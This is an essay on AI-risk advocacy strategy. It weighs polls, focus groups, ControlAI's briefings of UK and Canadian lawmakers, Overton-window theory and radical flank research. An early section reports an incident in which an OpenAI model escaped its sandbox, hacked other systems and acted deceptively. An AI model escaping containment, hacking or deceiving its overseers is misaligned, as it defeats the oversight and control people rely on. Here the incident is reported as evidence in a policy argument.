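A message about catastrophe may also need an example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages appeal to them. The first script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman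 and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face incident came out. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had looked like scaremongering to them in July now seemed plausible.

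Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures for it. The new script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Without random assignment, nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the incident. The incident is still the most plausible explanation for why catastrophe became believable, because the other changes gave people no new evidence of danger.

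*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read stories about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction has no past victims to describe, which puts it at a disadvantage and may partly explain why it did worse than jobs and children. Advocates who want to speak frankly about extinction could try making it more vivid before deciding to change the subject.

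### Which policies people support

Voters prefer a moderate policy to a ban by a wide margin when they choose between the two. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points, and the sample came from opt-in online panels.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
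|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% for standards | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for a ban | 20% |

The "ban" was closer to a pause, since it would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. The standards were fairly strong and would have required companies to include guardrails against AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. A voter who chose standards may have thought they would deal with the danger.

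The same voters answered a similar question very differently. When the pollsters asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Like the ban, this policy would stop a kind of AI until someone showed it was safe. But it would let companies keep improving today's systems up to the human level, and the pollsters offered no rival policy. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. A group that wants a pause could accurately cite the 82%, while its opponents could accurately cite the 21%.

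The most persuasive message therefore depends largely on which policy an organization wants. If it wants mandatory testing or a kill switch, it may not need to convince the public about extinction. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If the organization wants a halt, public worry about jobs and children probably won't be enough, because standards can satisfy people with those worries. The poll recorded what voters preferred on two days in June, so it can't show whether a campaign for a ban would make standards look more moderate, or whether voters who understood the case for a ban would still choose standards.

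### How ControlAI briefs politicians

The best evidence about lawmakers comes from ControlAI, which tells them about extinction at the first meeting. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group designs policies against superintelligence, then informs everyone with a role in the democratic process and asks each of them to take a public position. The policies include a ban on developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous precursors such as AI that automates AI research, and a licensing system for advanced development. The group attributes its early results to honest and direct conversation, without complicated political tactics.

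In Britain the campaign runs in five steps:

1. Staff contact a politician they have never met.
2. They brief the politician, in person or online, on the risk of extinction.
3. They ask for a signature on a short statement.
4. They seek a public statement from the politician.
5. They encourage action in Parliament.

The campaign started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. lgonza and a co-author, who assessed its results, report that it had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on UK politicians. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

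About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they were briefed went on to sign. This rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting. It also leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation, and they were presumably less interested than those who came. In an early pilot lasting less than three months, the rate was just over one in three. It may have risen because the briefings improved, or because later politicians could see that colleagues had already signed.

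Some signatories went further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a government report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment, which showed that some signatories would put their names to a real proposal. The Commons had not yet considered it in early May.

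In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. The group has since started a campaign there to prohibit its development. That is a much stronger request than the British one, so the campaign's results will be better evidence of whether politicians who accept the warning will also back a ban.

### How much the signatures show

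To find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and that more funding for it would be highly cost-effective. They disclosed a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on the draft, and much of the data on the group came from ControlAI itself. They published the assessment to invite criticism and gave enough figures for readers to check the main claims.

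The last column below counts only MPs, who can vote on bills in the elected chamber. I estimated only ControlAI's figure, by assuming that half of its Westminster signatories are MPs.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians, 192 of them MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
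| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited supporters twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but at the same rate among MPs. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited MPs much faster. About 46 MPs is only 7% of the House of Commons. The claim about efficiency is also less certain than it looks, because ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, while Zero Hour, with one or two such staff, gained between 22 and 45.

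The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in other ways. The eight campaigns were all well known and relatively successful, and each began with advantages that ControlAI lacked, such as founders with political connections or a public that already cared. The Big Ask had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organizations. US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who lgonza and the co-author could find had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began. On the other hand, new campaigns usually sign up the most sympathetic politicians first, so comparing a 16-month record with a five-year one favors ControlAI.

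The statement itself is mild. Signatories agree that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a global priority, which only reports what others have said. They also make the stronger claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But they ask only that the government keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. A Labour MP could sign without departing from the government's stated policy, and signing does not mean endorsing a ban. The campaign is therefore evidence that politicians will listen to a frank warning and then make a modest request, but not that they would support what ControlAI ultimately wants.

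Signing is also easy for a politician, since it doesn't commit them to any vote. lgonza and the co-author still consider it a fairly demanding request, because the politician takes a public position on an unfamiliar and somewhat controversial subject, whereas joining a parliamentary group or caucus requires almost nothing. That comparison between campaigns seems right, but the amendment's 11 co-sponsors are a better measure of how many politicians were ready to do more than sign.

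The most serious gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparison group. ControlAI didn't randomly brief some politicians on extinction and others on fraud or jobs, so its results don't show whether a milder message would have worked better. If half of the politicians sign after hearing about extinction, 70% might have signed after a milder briefing, or 30%. The campaign does show that frankness can win politicians' support, which weakens the claim that no politician will take it seriously.

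### Endorsements for a blunt book

Soares offers a different kind of evidence that influential people will accept a frank message. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts its most alarming claim in the title, and it won endorsements from people well outside AI safety, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials. These endorsements unsettled Soares's friend from the SB 1047 effort.

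But a book jacket lists only the people who agreed to endorse the book, not those who disliked the manuscript or never replied. The authors also naturally approached people they thought might be receptive. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, who must answer to voters and party leaders. No milder edition went out to similar readers, so there is nothing to compare the response with.

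An endorsement doesn't necessarily mean agreement either. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that he was skeptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but he still thought the policy proposals deserved serious consideration. This is encouraging for frank advocates in one respect, because it shows that someone can doubt the central claim and still be willing to discuss the policy.

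### Why the public and lawmakers seem to differ

Extinction is the least effective subject to raise in surveys of the public, but in ControlAI's meetings, almost half of the unconvinced politicians signed after hearing about it. Both results can be right because the surveys and the meetings differ in almost every way that affects persuasion.

The politicians had agreed to a meeting, and national security is part of their job, whereas a representative sample of the public includes many people with no interest in AI and no power over it. The politicians could also raise objections and hear replies, while respondents in the American test gave each message a few seconds. Attention seems to matter, since members of the public in the Harvard audience became more worried after spending an hour on the subject, although they had also chosen to come.

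The messenger also differed, because a briefing comes from a person who can seem sensible or foolish, while the sentences in a message test have no particular speaker. Warnings from AI executives did little to persuade Engagious' conservative participants, yet politicians from several parties signed ControlAI's statement, which opens with such warnings. Politicians may give more weight to who has endorsed a claim, or the briefings may have given them other reasons that the statement leaves out.

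Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was best, while ControlAI counted how many people said yes to one. A message about extinction could lose every comparison with one about child safety and still persuade half of the politicians who hear it. It could also fail to interest most of the public while strongly motivating a few people. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these emails produced only five to ten signatories, so this motivated minority has been less effective than the briefings.

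For a group that needs millions of supporters, this evidence favours starting with harms people can already see. It gives less reason to avoid mentioning extinction to legislators. It doesn't show that the group should hide its larger aim from either audience, because a campaigner can begin with jobs or children and then say what worries the group most. Engagious' recommended message does this, moving from present problems to a recent incident and then to the possibility that AI itself becomes a threat.

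None of these studies tested how people respond when they know a group wants more than it is asking for. The survey messages had no organization behind them, and ControlAI publishes its aim. So the results can show some of what a group gains by changing its subject or its request, but not what it loses if people later discover why it made the change.

### An experiment that would test moderation

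A direct test would keep the organization, the briefer and the length of the meeting the same, and vary only what the organization said it wanted. Suppose that it privately wants a worldwide halt. Researchers could randomly assign legislators to one of three briefings:

- **Moderation:** the briefer asks for a reporting rule, gives a modest reason and doesn't mention a halt.
- **Open compromise:** the briefer asks for the same rule, explains the fear of extinction and says that the organization would prefer a halt.
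- **The full demand:** the briefer explains the fear of extinction and asks for a halt.

Some weeks later, half of the legislators in each group would receive a news article reporting that the organization wants a halt, which would be news only to those who heard the moderate briefing. The researchers would measure what legislators believed about the risk, which policies they supported and what they did, including whether they sponsored a bill. They would also record whether each legislator agreed to a second meeting, to measure any loss of access.

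Such a trial would have to be large. If 48.5% of legislators signed after one briefing and 38.5% after another, researchers would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three briefings would therefore take about 1,140 lawmakers, without dividing the groups further to test the effect of exposure. That is about four times the number ControlAI had briefed by March 2026. Detecting a 20-point difference would take only about 90 people in each group. American state legislatures have enough members for the larger trial. Assigning each legislature a single briefing would prevent colleagues from comparing different versions, but it would require a bigger sample.

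Few organizations would agree to mislead lawmakers for an experiment and then reveal that they had done so. A public survey could test part of the question more easily. Researchers could show everyone a real group's modest request, then tell a random half about the stronger aim the group has already published, and compare the two halves' support for the request and trust in the group. Researchers would learn less about lawmakers, who have to decide whether to deal with the same organization again.

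## Whether stating a goal changes what is politically acceptable

Many campaigners want to persuade individual legislators and also to change what any legislator can safely support. Both sides of the argument about moderation appeal to the Overton window, the range of policies that are politically acceptable at a given time. Advocates of frankness expect that talking openly about a ban will make a ban easier to discuss, or at least make strict regulation look mild. Advocates of moderation expect that passing a modest law now will make a stronger one easier to pass later.

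### What Overton meant by the window

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain what think tanks are for. His colleague Lehman (2009) recalls that Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue from less free at the bottom to more free at the top. He made the scale vertical to avoid comparison with left and right. In education, the scale runs from compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools to no government role at all. At any one time, only a range of neighbouring policies is safe for a politician who wants to be re-elected.

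According to the Mackinac Center, a brave politician occasionally moves the window, but it usually moves through slow changes in social norms. On this view, someone with an idea outside the window should build public support first. Lehman later wrote in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that shifting the window always involves persuading people to prefer, or at least accept, a new policy.

The term then acquired a different meaning. In Glenn Beck's bestselling 2010 thriller, also called *The Overton Window*, the conspirators "put a false extreme at both ends" so that the choices in the middle look moderate. The New Republic credits the novel with spreading the idea that moving the window is a trick. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, calls this the "mutant" version. Overton's advocate tries to convince people that a policy is good, whereas in the mutant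 version activists can demand something they don't want to make other demands look more moderate. Yglesias quotes advice from *Beautiful Trouble*, a guide for activists, that people who want a public health insurance option should promote those who demand a fully public system.

That advice is the opposite of strategic moderation, since it means supporting a stronger aim than you hold. Yglesias's criticism therefore doesn't apply to a group like MIRI, which wants the shutdown it asks for. The two versions may also be harder to separate than he suggests. The New Republic reports that Overton recommended arguing for "unthinkable" ideas over small changes to accepted ones, and likens this to asking for a lot in a negotiation. Overton died in 2003 without writing the idea down, so most of what anyone knows about it comes from Lehman.

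Three mechanisms could change what is politically acceptable. A large demand may make a smaller one look reasonable (contrast), a small win may bring the larger goal closer (the ratchet), or an outside event may change what people think is possible, regardless of what advocates say (a shock).

### Contrast

The best-known evidence for contrast is an experiment that Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975. Their assistants stopped 72 students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Some had first refused a much larger request, to volunteer every week for two years at a juvenile detention centre. Half of these students agreed to the zoo trip, compared with about one in six of those who heard only the small request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, because the persuader expects the first request to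 be refused.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similar rates of agreement. According to Genschow's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus with the same questions.

But people who agree to a request don't always carry it out. *‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (Donovan, 2012) describes an analysis by Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe of 35 years of studies. The technique clearly increased verbal agreement, but its correlation with what people then did was only .126, which was not statistically significant. If about half of people follow through, a correlation of that size means a gap in follow-through of roughly 13 percentage points, so the effect could be useful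 but could also be zero. The difference between agreeing and acting matters to a campaigner who needs a senator to sponsor a bill, not just express support in a meeting.

The technique may work through reciprocity rather than contrast. Cialdini's explanation was that when someone gives up a demand, the listener feels obliged to give something back. When his team told another group of students about both favours and let them choose either, only a quarter agreed to the zoo trip, not much more than without the large request. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the small request. The Cologne results also supported Cialdini's explanation.

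This makes the technique hard to apply to policy, where the large and small demands often come from different groups. If MIRI asks for a shutdown and a think tank asks for audits, the think tank has made no concession that the senator might feel obliged to return. Radical groups may still help moderate ones in other ways. The senator also has staff, weeks to think and opponents who will keep repeating the large demand. And a group that retreats from a ban to a reporting rule may look as if it plans to push for the ban later.

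Experiments on policy opinions provide somewhat better evidence for contrast. *Anchoring Political Preferences* reports experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence a person's later answer. Although arbitrary numbers often affect judgements in psychology experiments, they did not affect policy preferences. Politically relevant numbers that clearly matched the proposal had strong effects.

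The most direct test is a set of six survey experiments published in 2017. Americans chose among policies on several issues, and some of them also saw an extreme liberal or conservative option. The extreme option made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that policy rose. People's own positions on the issues did not appear to change. The experiments did not include opponents who might link the mainstream policy to the extreme one.

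Health care may be a case where stating a larger goal made a smaller one more acceptable. Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* observes that a public option was radical two decades ago and now looks moderate next to Medicare for All. Yglesias agrees that Bernie Sanders's campaign for a single public insurer made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan seem tame. But he thinks this worked because the larger idea was reasonable in itself. Canada has such a system, and so do older Americans. A ban on superintelligence has no such working example, so its advocates have more persuading to do before it can make milder proposals look sensible.

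In AI, louder demands for a ban also can't add much public support for mandatory standards by making them look moderate, because the great majority of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll already preferred such standards to no regulation. The contrast might do more to persuade politicians who fear looking hostile to the industry, but nobody has tested this.

Contrast can also work against the stronger demand. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* points out that someone can push a position out of the Overton window by creating a new moderate position, which makes the old one an extreme. Leahy and Gabe made this complaint about calling responsible scaling policies a "middle ground".

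### The ratchet

Someone who relies on the ratchet asks for a measure that can pass now, expecting each win to be hard to reverse and to make the next step smaller. A participant in a 2024 forum discussion about AI policy argued that advocates had become too attached to the metaphor of the Overton window. The participant said it obscures the risk of backfire, because people trying to open a real window don't accidentally close it. The participant thought the more effective lobbyists in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and also "shrink the size of the ask" for the policy they ideally want. The farm lobby, for example, quietly makes friends with everyone and collects subsidies worth more than $10 billion a year.

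The AI example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It gave a government office the legal authority to collect information about frontier models. Congress could later expand that office instead of creating one. By then some officials would know how to use the information, and it would seem natural for the government to have it. On this reasoning, even someone who expects a crisis within five years is better placed in 2029 after winning a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026. The participant made an exception for people who expect a crisis too soon for anyone to build on early wins, and thought they would do better to pursue an adequate policy, even with a small chance of getting it.

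The example is weaker now because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. An executive order does less to lock in a policy than a law does, since the next president can cancel it alone, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in both houses. However, the Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, under a new name.

Others in the discussion doubted that Washington rewards small requests. One, who had long worked there, said that Congress now passes few bills, and that these tend to be either transformative or huge must-pass packages. The packages do leave some room for the ratchet, because legislators add many small proposals to them. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who wasted their time or didn't understand why a proposal needed a particular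 committee's approval, but none complained about radical ideas. These are impressions from people with a stake in the argument, and the participant who defended the ratchet admitted knowing of little systematic evidence either way.

The opposing worry is that a small win reduces the pressure for a larger one. Legislators who have passed a reporting rule can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and voters may believe them. There is some evidence for this from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a much milder measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default. The mild measure seemed to offer a painless solution. When the researchers told people how little it would achieve, it no longer drew support away from the tax.

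If this carries over to AI, asking for a small measure is less dangerous than letting people think it is enough. A group could ask for annual safety reports and say in the same meeting that reports won't prevent a catastrophe. This open compromise keeps the benefit of the ratchet while reducing the risk of complacency. A group that understates its goals can't give this warning fully without revealing that it wants more.

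### Outside shocks

Contrast and the ratchet both depend on advocates moving the window, but events may move it further. Lehman accepts this, and wrote that Covid-19 pushed the window sharply towards government control, so that the public tolerated closures and travel bans it would have rejected weeks earlier.

In AI the clearest shock was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. For years before, many effective altruists who feared extinction had chosen their words to avoid sounding alarmist. They wrote about "global catastrophes", discussed alignment in technical terms and tried to earn the respect of machine learning researchers before making stronger claims. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the public became interested in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and warned openly about the technology, and the heads of the leading companies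 signed the statement on extinction the same month. Most people who heard these warnings had never encountered the earlier, more cautious work.

The events of 2026 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Hugging Face incident, for example, gave people in Engagious's focus groups a reason to believe warnings of catastrophe, which rewording the warnings could not have done.

Direct briefings can still win over some politicians without a fresh shock, since ControlAI collected its British signatures before the full story of that incident came out. But those briefings came after ChatGPT's release and might have gone worse in 2021. A shock also doesn't determine which policy people will choose. Lehman notes that after the lockdowns began, supporters and opponents still had to persuade the public that the benefits of the restrictions did or didn't outweigh the harms.

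If shocks matter most, an organization should worry about what it will be able to say when one arrives. If it has spent years talking about milder dangers, it will have to explain why it is only now raising the larger one, when most people are listening, whereas a group that has described that danger plainly all along can point to its record.

### "Defund the police" and same-sex marriage

"Defund the police" is the best-known recent attempt to use contrast deliberately. Activists took up the slogan in 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Some wanted to abolish police forces, while others wanted to move part of the police budget to social services and expected the harsher slogan to make this look moderate. Yglesias quotes the critic Emily VanDerWerff's claim that merely stating a related phrase, "abolish the police", "shifts the Overton window" even for people who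 vehemently disagree.

There was little support for this strategy in the polls. In June 2020, ABC News and Ipsos found that 34% of Americans supported the call to defund the police and 64% opposed it. Without the slogan, support for moving police money into mental health, housing and education was only five points higher, at 39%. Other reforms were far more popular, such as banning chokeholds, which 82% supported in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month.

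Cutting police budgets became less acceptable as the slogan "defund the police" spread, whereas contrast should have made it more acceptable. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who wanted less spending on their local police fell from 25% in June 2020 to 15% in September 2021, while the share who wanted more rose from 31% to 47%. Murders rose by almost 30% in 2020, which probably explains much of the change.

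Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats in general, including many who had never supported it. Early in 2021 Yglesias wrote that police reform had become a subject Democratic leaders wanted to avoid "at all costs". That was a little too strong, since the House passed a police reform bill named after Floyd that March. The bill died in the Senate, and nobody can say whether it would have passed without the slogan. But the episode shows that opponents pick the least popular demand to talk about, which the survey experiments left out.

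The history of same-sex marriage better supports stating a goal early. Yglesias writes that in 1991 even politicians friendly to gay rights would not have considered it. Writers such as Andrew Sullivan argued for it anyway because they thought it was right, not to make something else look moderate. Gallup found 27% support in 1996 and 60% in 2015, the year the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. Politicians mostly followed public opinion, as Overton would have predicted. Barack Obama publicly endorsed same-sex marriage only in 2012, after polls had begun to show majority support.

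Winning civil unions also seems to have helped lead to same-sex marriage. Vermont created civil unions in 2000 and legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, and Connecticut took the same steps in 2005 and 2008. Civil unions did not end the pressure for marriage in these states, perhaps because campaigners kept saying that civil unions were not enough.

Campaigning openly for same-sex marriage also led to setbacks. In November 2004, a year after the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex marriage, voters in 11 states approved constitutional bans, and the strategy looked like a disaster. Campaigners later changed the reasons they gave but kept the same goal. Around 2010 the group Freedom to Marry began to talk less about legal rights and benefits and more about love and commitment, and in 2012 the movement won all four of its statewide votes. An AI group could likewise look for a more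 persuasive explanation of why it wants a ban while continuing to say that it wants one.

The comparison has limits. The campaign had more than 20 years, and millions of people changed their minds after a friend or relative came out. Groups that expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, and people have no similar personal connection to the danger these groups describe.

### Whether anyone can forecast the effect

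An essay published on AI safety forums in 2026 argues that both sides wrongly assume campaigners can predict how their own words will move the Overton window. Its author accepts that the window exists and that it moves. But even the direct effect of a statement is uncertain, because audiences hear different things and the press selects what to report. Second-order effects are harder to predict, because the campaigner has to guess how allies, opponents and officials will react, and then how they will react to one another, while all of them are trying to influence the outcome too. Someone who takes a mild position today so that a stronger one will be acceptable in two years is therefore relying on a forecast that nobody knows how to make.

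The author suggests that people believe they can make such forecasts because only the successes become famous. It is easy to explain afterwards how same-sex marriage became acceptable, but few people study the clever slogans that had no effect. The case for waiting is also impossible to refute, since a cautious person can always say that the right moment hasn't come. This makes it easy to mistake fear for strategy, and people who hear nobody else state the goal may hold back too.

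The author's main AI example is the effective altruists' caution before ChatGPT. In the author's account, years of patience left what was politically acceptable unchanged and made the movement's public statements diverge from what its members thought. The author concedes that this account is itself told in hindsight, that some of the patient work on credibility probably helped, and that many effective altruists were never sure the danger was so great.

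One could reply that if nobody can forecast the effects of speech, nobody knows that frankness works better either. The author answers that a direct argument depends less on a forecast. Other people can respond to it, so the speaker learns which objections recur and who really agrees. This is an advantage, but it matters more to a writer testing whether an idea is true than to a lobbyist with one chance to influence a bill.

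The author accepts that gradual strategies have sometimes succeeded and that lawyers deliberately bring cases in a planned order. Legislative negotiation, diplomacy and professional election campaigns may also be exceptions. Planning works best when the audience is well defined, few steps separate the words from the result, an institution supports the effort, and quick feedback lets people correct mistakes.

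These exceptions cover a good deal of what AI policy groups do. A lobbyist who asks a committee for an audit requirement, because its chair has said that a licensing scheme will fail, needs to predict only a few votes and will soon learn the result. A group that plays down extinction for years to make the public readier to hear about it later has to make a long chain of guesses about a vast audience, and it can't tell whether the plan is working. The argument is therefore much stronger against softening a message to prepare public opinion than against asking for a smaller bill. Even the lobbyist doesn't need to pretend that the smaller bill is all the group wants. The author recommends that people who still think raising some subject would do harm say openly that they won't discuss it.

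## How radical groups affect moderate ones

A group that wants a pause in AI development but asks only for audits can benefit when a more radical group demands the pause, because audits may then look sensible by comparison. But if the radicals do something that disgusts people, the moderate group may share the blame, especially if people know that it also wants a pause. Sociologists call the benefit a positive radical flank effect and the harm a negative one.

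Radical groups can make moderate ones look less extreme by comparison. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones at cars may feel more in common with a group that runs teach-ins, and support it more. Officials and companies may settle with the moderates because they see the radicals as a threat and would rather not deal with them. Disruption also attracts news coverage, and some people who learn about a problem that way look for a respectable group to join. Donors may give to moderates hoping to keep radicals from taking over the cause.

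The same news story can instead lead to guilt by association, in which onlookers treat both groups as one and judge the moderates by what the radicals did. In a backlash, people turn against the cause itself and may elect its opponents or accept harsher policing of every protest.

A group can be radical in what it demands or in how it behaves, and most studies vary only the behaviour. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, began by occupying oil depots and blockading trucks (Waging Nonviolence, 2023), and later threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Yet it demanded only an end to new oil and gas projects, and the Labour Party made a similar promise, to issue no new exploration licences, before winning the 2024 election. MIRI makes a radical demand, a worldwide shutdown, but pursues it with books and briefings. Strategic moderation means softening demands, so studies of disruptive tactics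 such as roadblocks are weaker evidence about it than campaigners on either side tend to assume.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named the effect in 1984, looked for it in the finances of American civil rights organizations. Many people believed that Black radicals had provoked a white backlash that hurt the whole movement. Haines disputed this in a book that Morgan (1990) reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines ordered seven organizations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and traced what foundations, churches, unions and other outside supporters gave them between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while outside income at SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, fell after 1965.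 Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

The data are poor, because 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. Television also showed police attacking peaceful marchers in these years, which could have led donors to give more even without any radicals to compare the moderates with. And SNCC's demands and tactics both grew more militant after 1965, so it's impossible to tell from its accounts which change drove donors away.

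Haines also argued that the threat of unrest helped moderates get laws passed. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both met long-standing demands of the moderate organizations. Morgan names the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers among the groups whose threat of violence supposedly made officials prefer the moderates. The Panthers formed only in 1966, so they can't have influenced either law, and the argument has to rest on other groups and on the riots of the period.

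### Radical demands and radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that varied a group's demands and tactics separately. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others that it wanted to end all human use of animals. They also read either that its members marched peacefully or that they blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on farms.

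The table gives average support on a seven-point scale. The two figures of "about 5.1" are averages of the results that Simpson and colleagues report for each combination of demand and tactics.

| Description of the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand | 4.46 | about 5.1 |
| Radical demand | 2.53 | about 5.1 |
| Moderate tactics | 3.94 | 5.01 |
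| Radical tactics | 2.99 | 5.25 |

The radical demand badly hurt the group that made it. It did not increase support for the moderates, although people identified with them slightly more. Radical tactics did less harm to the group that used them and gave the moderates a small boost.

The second experiment, which the team registered in advance, described climate groups to 1,656 people. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its tactics also varied between marching and violence, which meant damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. When the first group used the radical tactics, support for a second, peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and people became slightly more willing to attend the second group's events or sign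 its petitions. The first group's radical demand had no significant effect on any measure of how people saw the second group.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because the public trusts actions over mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. Their finding suggests that MIRI's call for a shutdown may do little to make the think tanks look reasonable. This seems to conflict with the 2017 survey experiments, in which adding an extreme policy increased support for a mainstream one. However, participants in those experiments compared policies, while Simpson and colleagues asked people to judge groups. A call for a shutdown might therefore increase support for an audit bill without improving the public's view of the group that wrote the bill.

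The boost from radical tactics was also small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, and the design made a boost easier to find. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes contrast more likely, and no opponent tried to link them. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one, the benefit could shrink or become a harm.

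### A motorway blockade and its imitators in the laboratory

Social Change Lab tested the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had advance notice and surveyed 1,741 people just before the campaign, then 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil increased, the more they tended to warm to Friends of the Earth. Brent Simpson, who worked on the earlier experiments, also co-wrote the journal version of this study, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), so the two projects are not fully independent.

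The study had no comparison group, and COP27, the annual United Nations climate summit, opened two days after the first survey. Social Change Lab attributes a rise in support for climate policies to the summit, but argues that the summit can't explain the link between the two organizations, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who started following climate news that fortnight would probably have heard more about both organizations.

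Even if greater awareness of Just Stop Oil caused greater support for Friends of the Earth, it explains only about a third of the total rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support, which accounts for a rise of about 0.02 points. The results also suggest some polarization. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, while those who didn't tended to support them less. The evidence that the blockade itself caused this split was weak.

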